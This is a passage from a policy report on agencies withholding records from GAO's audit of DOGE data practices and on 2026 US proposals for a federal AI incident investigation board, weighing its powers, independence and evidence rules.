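*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Education cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records. GAO replied in its report that it had a legal right to the records and had routinely obtained and protected similar ones from these agencies. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO could not audit an agency at the request of a committee's senior opposition member. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies in all challenged GAO's authority.

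A refusal is more suspicious when an agency used to release similar records, but a new policy of resisting GAO would also explain it. GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had the necessary controls. The evidence supported that conclusion, but not the stronger one that security had failed, and GAO did not draw it.

Two earlier audits suggest that GAO meant "could not be determined" literally, not as a polite accusation: when it had adequate records, it published one reassuring finding and one critical one. At the NLRB, sign-in logs supported a finding that the team had not used the systems. At the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments, GAO found that incomplete controls had led to a DOGE team member failing to secure information properly.

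The audit still left the central question unanswered. GAO can sue an agency for records but has hardly ever done so, and a list of refusals puts pressure on an agency only if Congress or voters care about it.

### Proposals for an AI investigation body

The organisations that investigate AI harms have very different powers, and some have a stake in the outcome. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) reviewed what followed more than a thousand AI incidents and found formal investigations in 357, about a third. Government bodies led 220 of them, news organisations 77 and AI companies 72, with some overlap. Companies need not publish what they find. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically require them to report the results. Ezell and colleagues want governments to build their own capacity to investigate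 causes, as they have in aviation and finance.

Members of the US Congress made several proposals in 2026:

- In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.
- Another July bill would make developers report incidents and preserve forensic records, as well as build a way to shut their models down, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).
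- In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate cyberattacks driven by AI, as Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports.
- In November, members of both parties backed a cyber and AI review board, the subject of DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

A board that investigates only cyberattacks could have examined the Medicare portal breach but not a wrongful debt or a fatal crash. Giving the board a wider remit would make it more useful but also bring it into conflict with the bodies that already investigate those harms.

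A board would need the power to compel records from vendors, integrators and operators, and to freeze a model before its vendor changes it. The EU's scientific panel, which helps supervise general-purpose AI models, can raise concerns but cannot itself compel access, according to *The Law of Stop*.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body without legal powers that would ask AI companies who has the authority to stop their work, judge their answers in public and make any missing answer visible. The body could start without waiting for legislation, but a company that expects its answer to look bad may prefer not to give one. The proposal evidently allows for this risk, because the body would close after two years if no laboratory or fund took part.

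Staff with security clearances could read evidence that ordinary investigators cannot. Clearances would not necessarily give them access to military cases, since even the NTSB generally has no authority over accidents involving only military aircraft. Congress would have to grant that access expressly, and the Pentagon would probably resist.

The hardest choice may be how far to protect a board's evidence from use in lawsuits. The NTSB model keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but allows some of the facts to be used. Companies might cooperate more readily if the protection were wider. But an AI vendor may hold the only record of what its system did, so protecting that record could leave victims with no case. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the board's analysis and the interviews it conducts, but not logs that existed before the investigation began.

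Some opponents see no need for new rules. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports Republican complaints that the government is not enforcing the laws it already has. GAO's experience partly supports this objection, because a legal right to records achieved little when agencies ignored it. A new board would therefore need a quick way to get a court order. But enforcing existing law would not replace investigation, since a system can cause harm without anyone breaking the law.

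Independence is another concern. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to study major hacks, could not issue subpoenas. The government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Fixed terms and a founding statute would make such a dismissal harder.

Another objection is that AI is too varied for one board, since a car crash investigation requires knowledge of brakes and a benefits scandal requires knowledge of welfare law. Crash investigators, auditors and inquiries could instead borrow AI specialists, some with security clearances, from a small permanent team. Such a team would cost less than a full board and avoid duplicating existing expertise. However, the specialists would have only the powers of the body that borrowed them, so they could not get records from an agency that had already refused that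 body.
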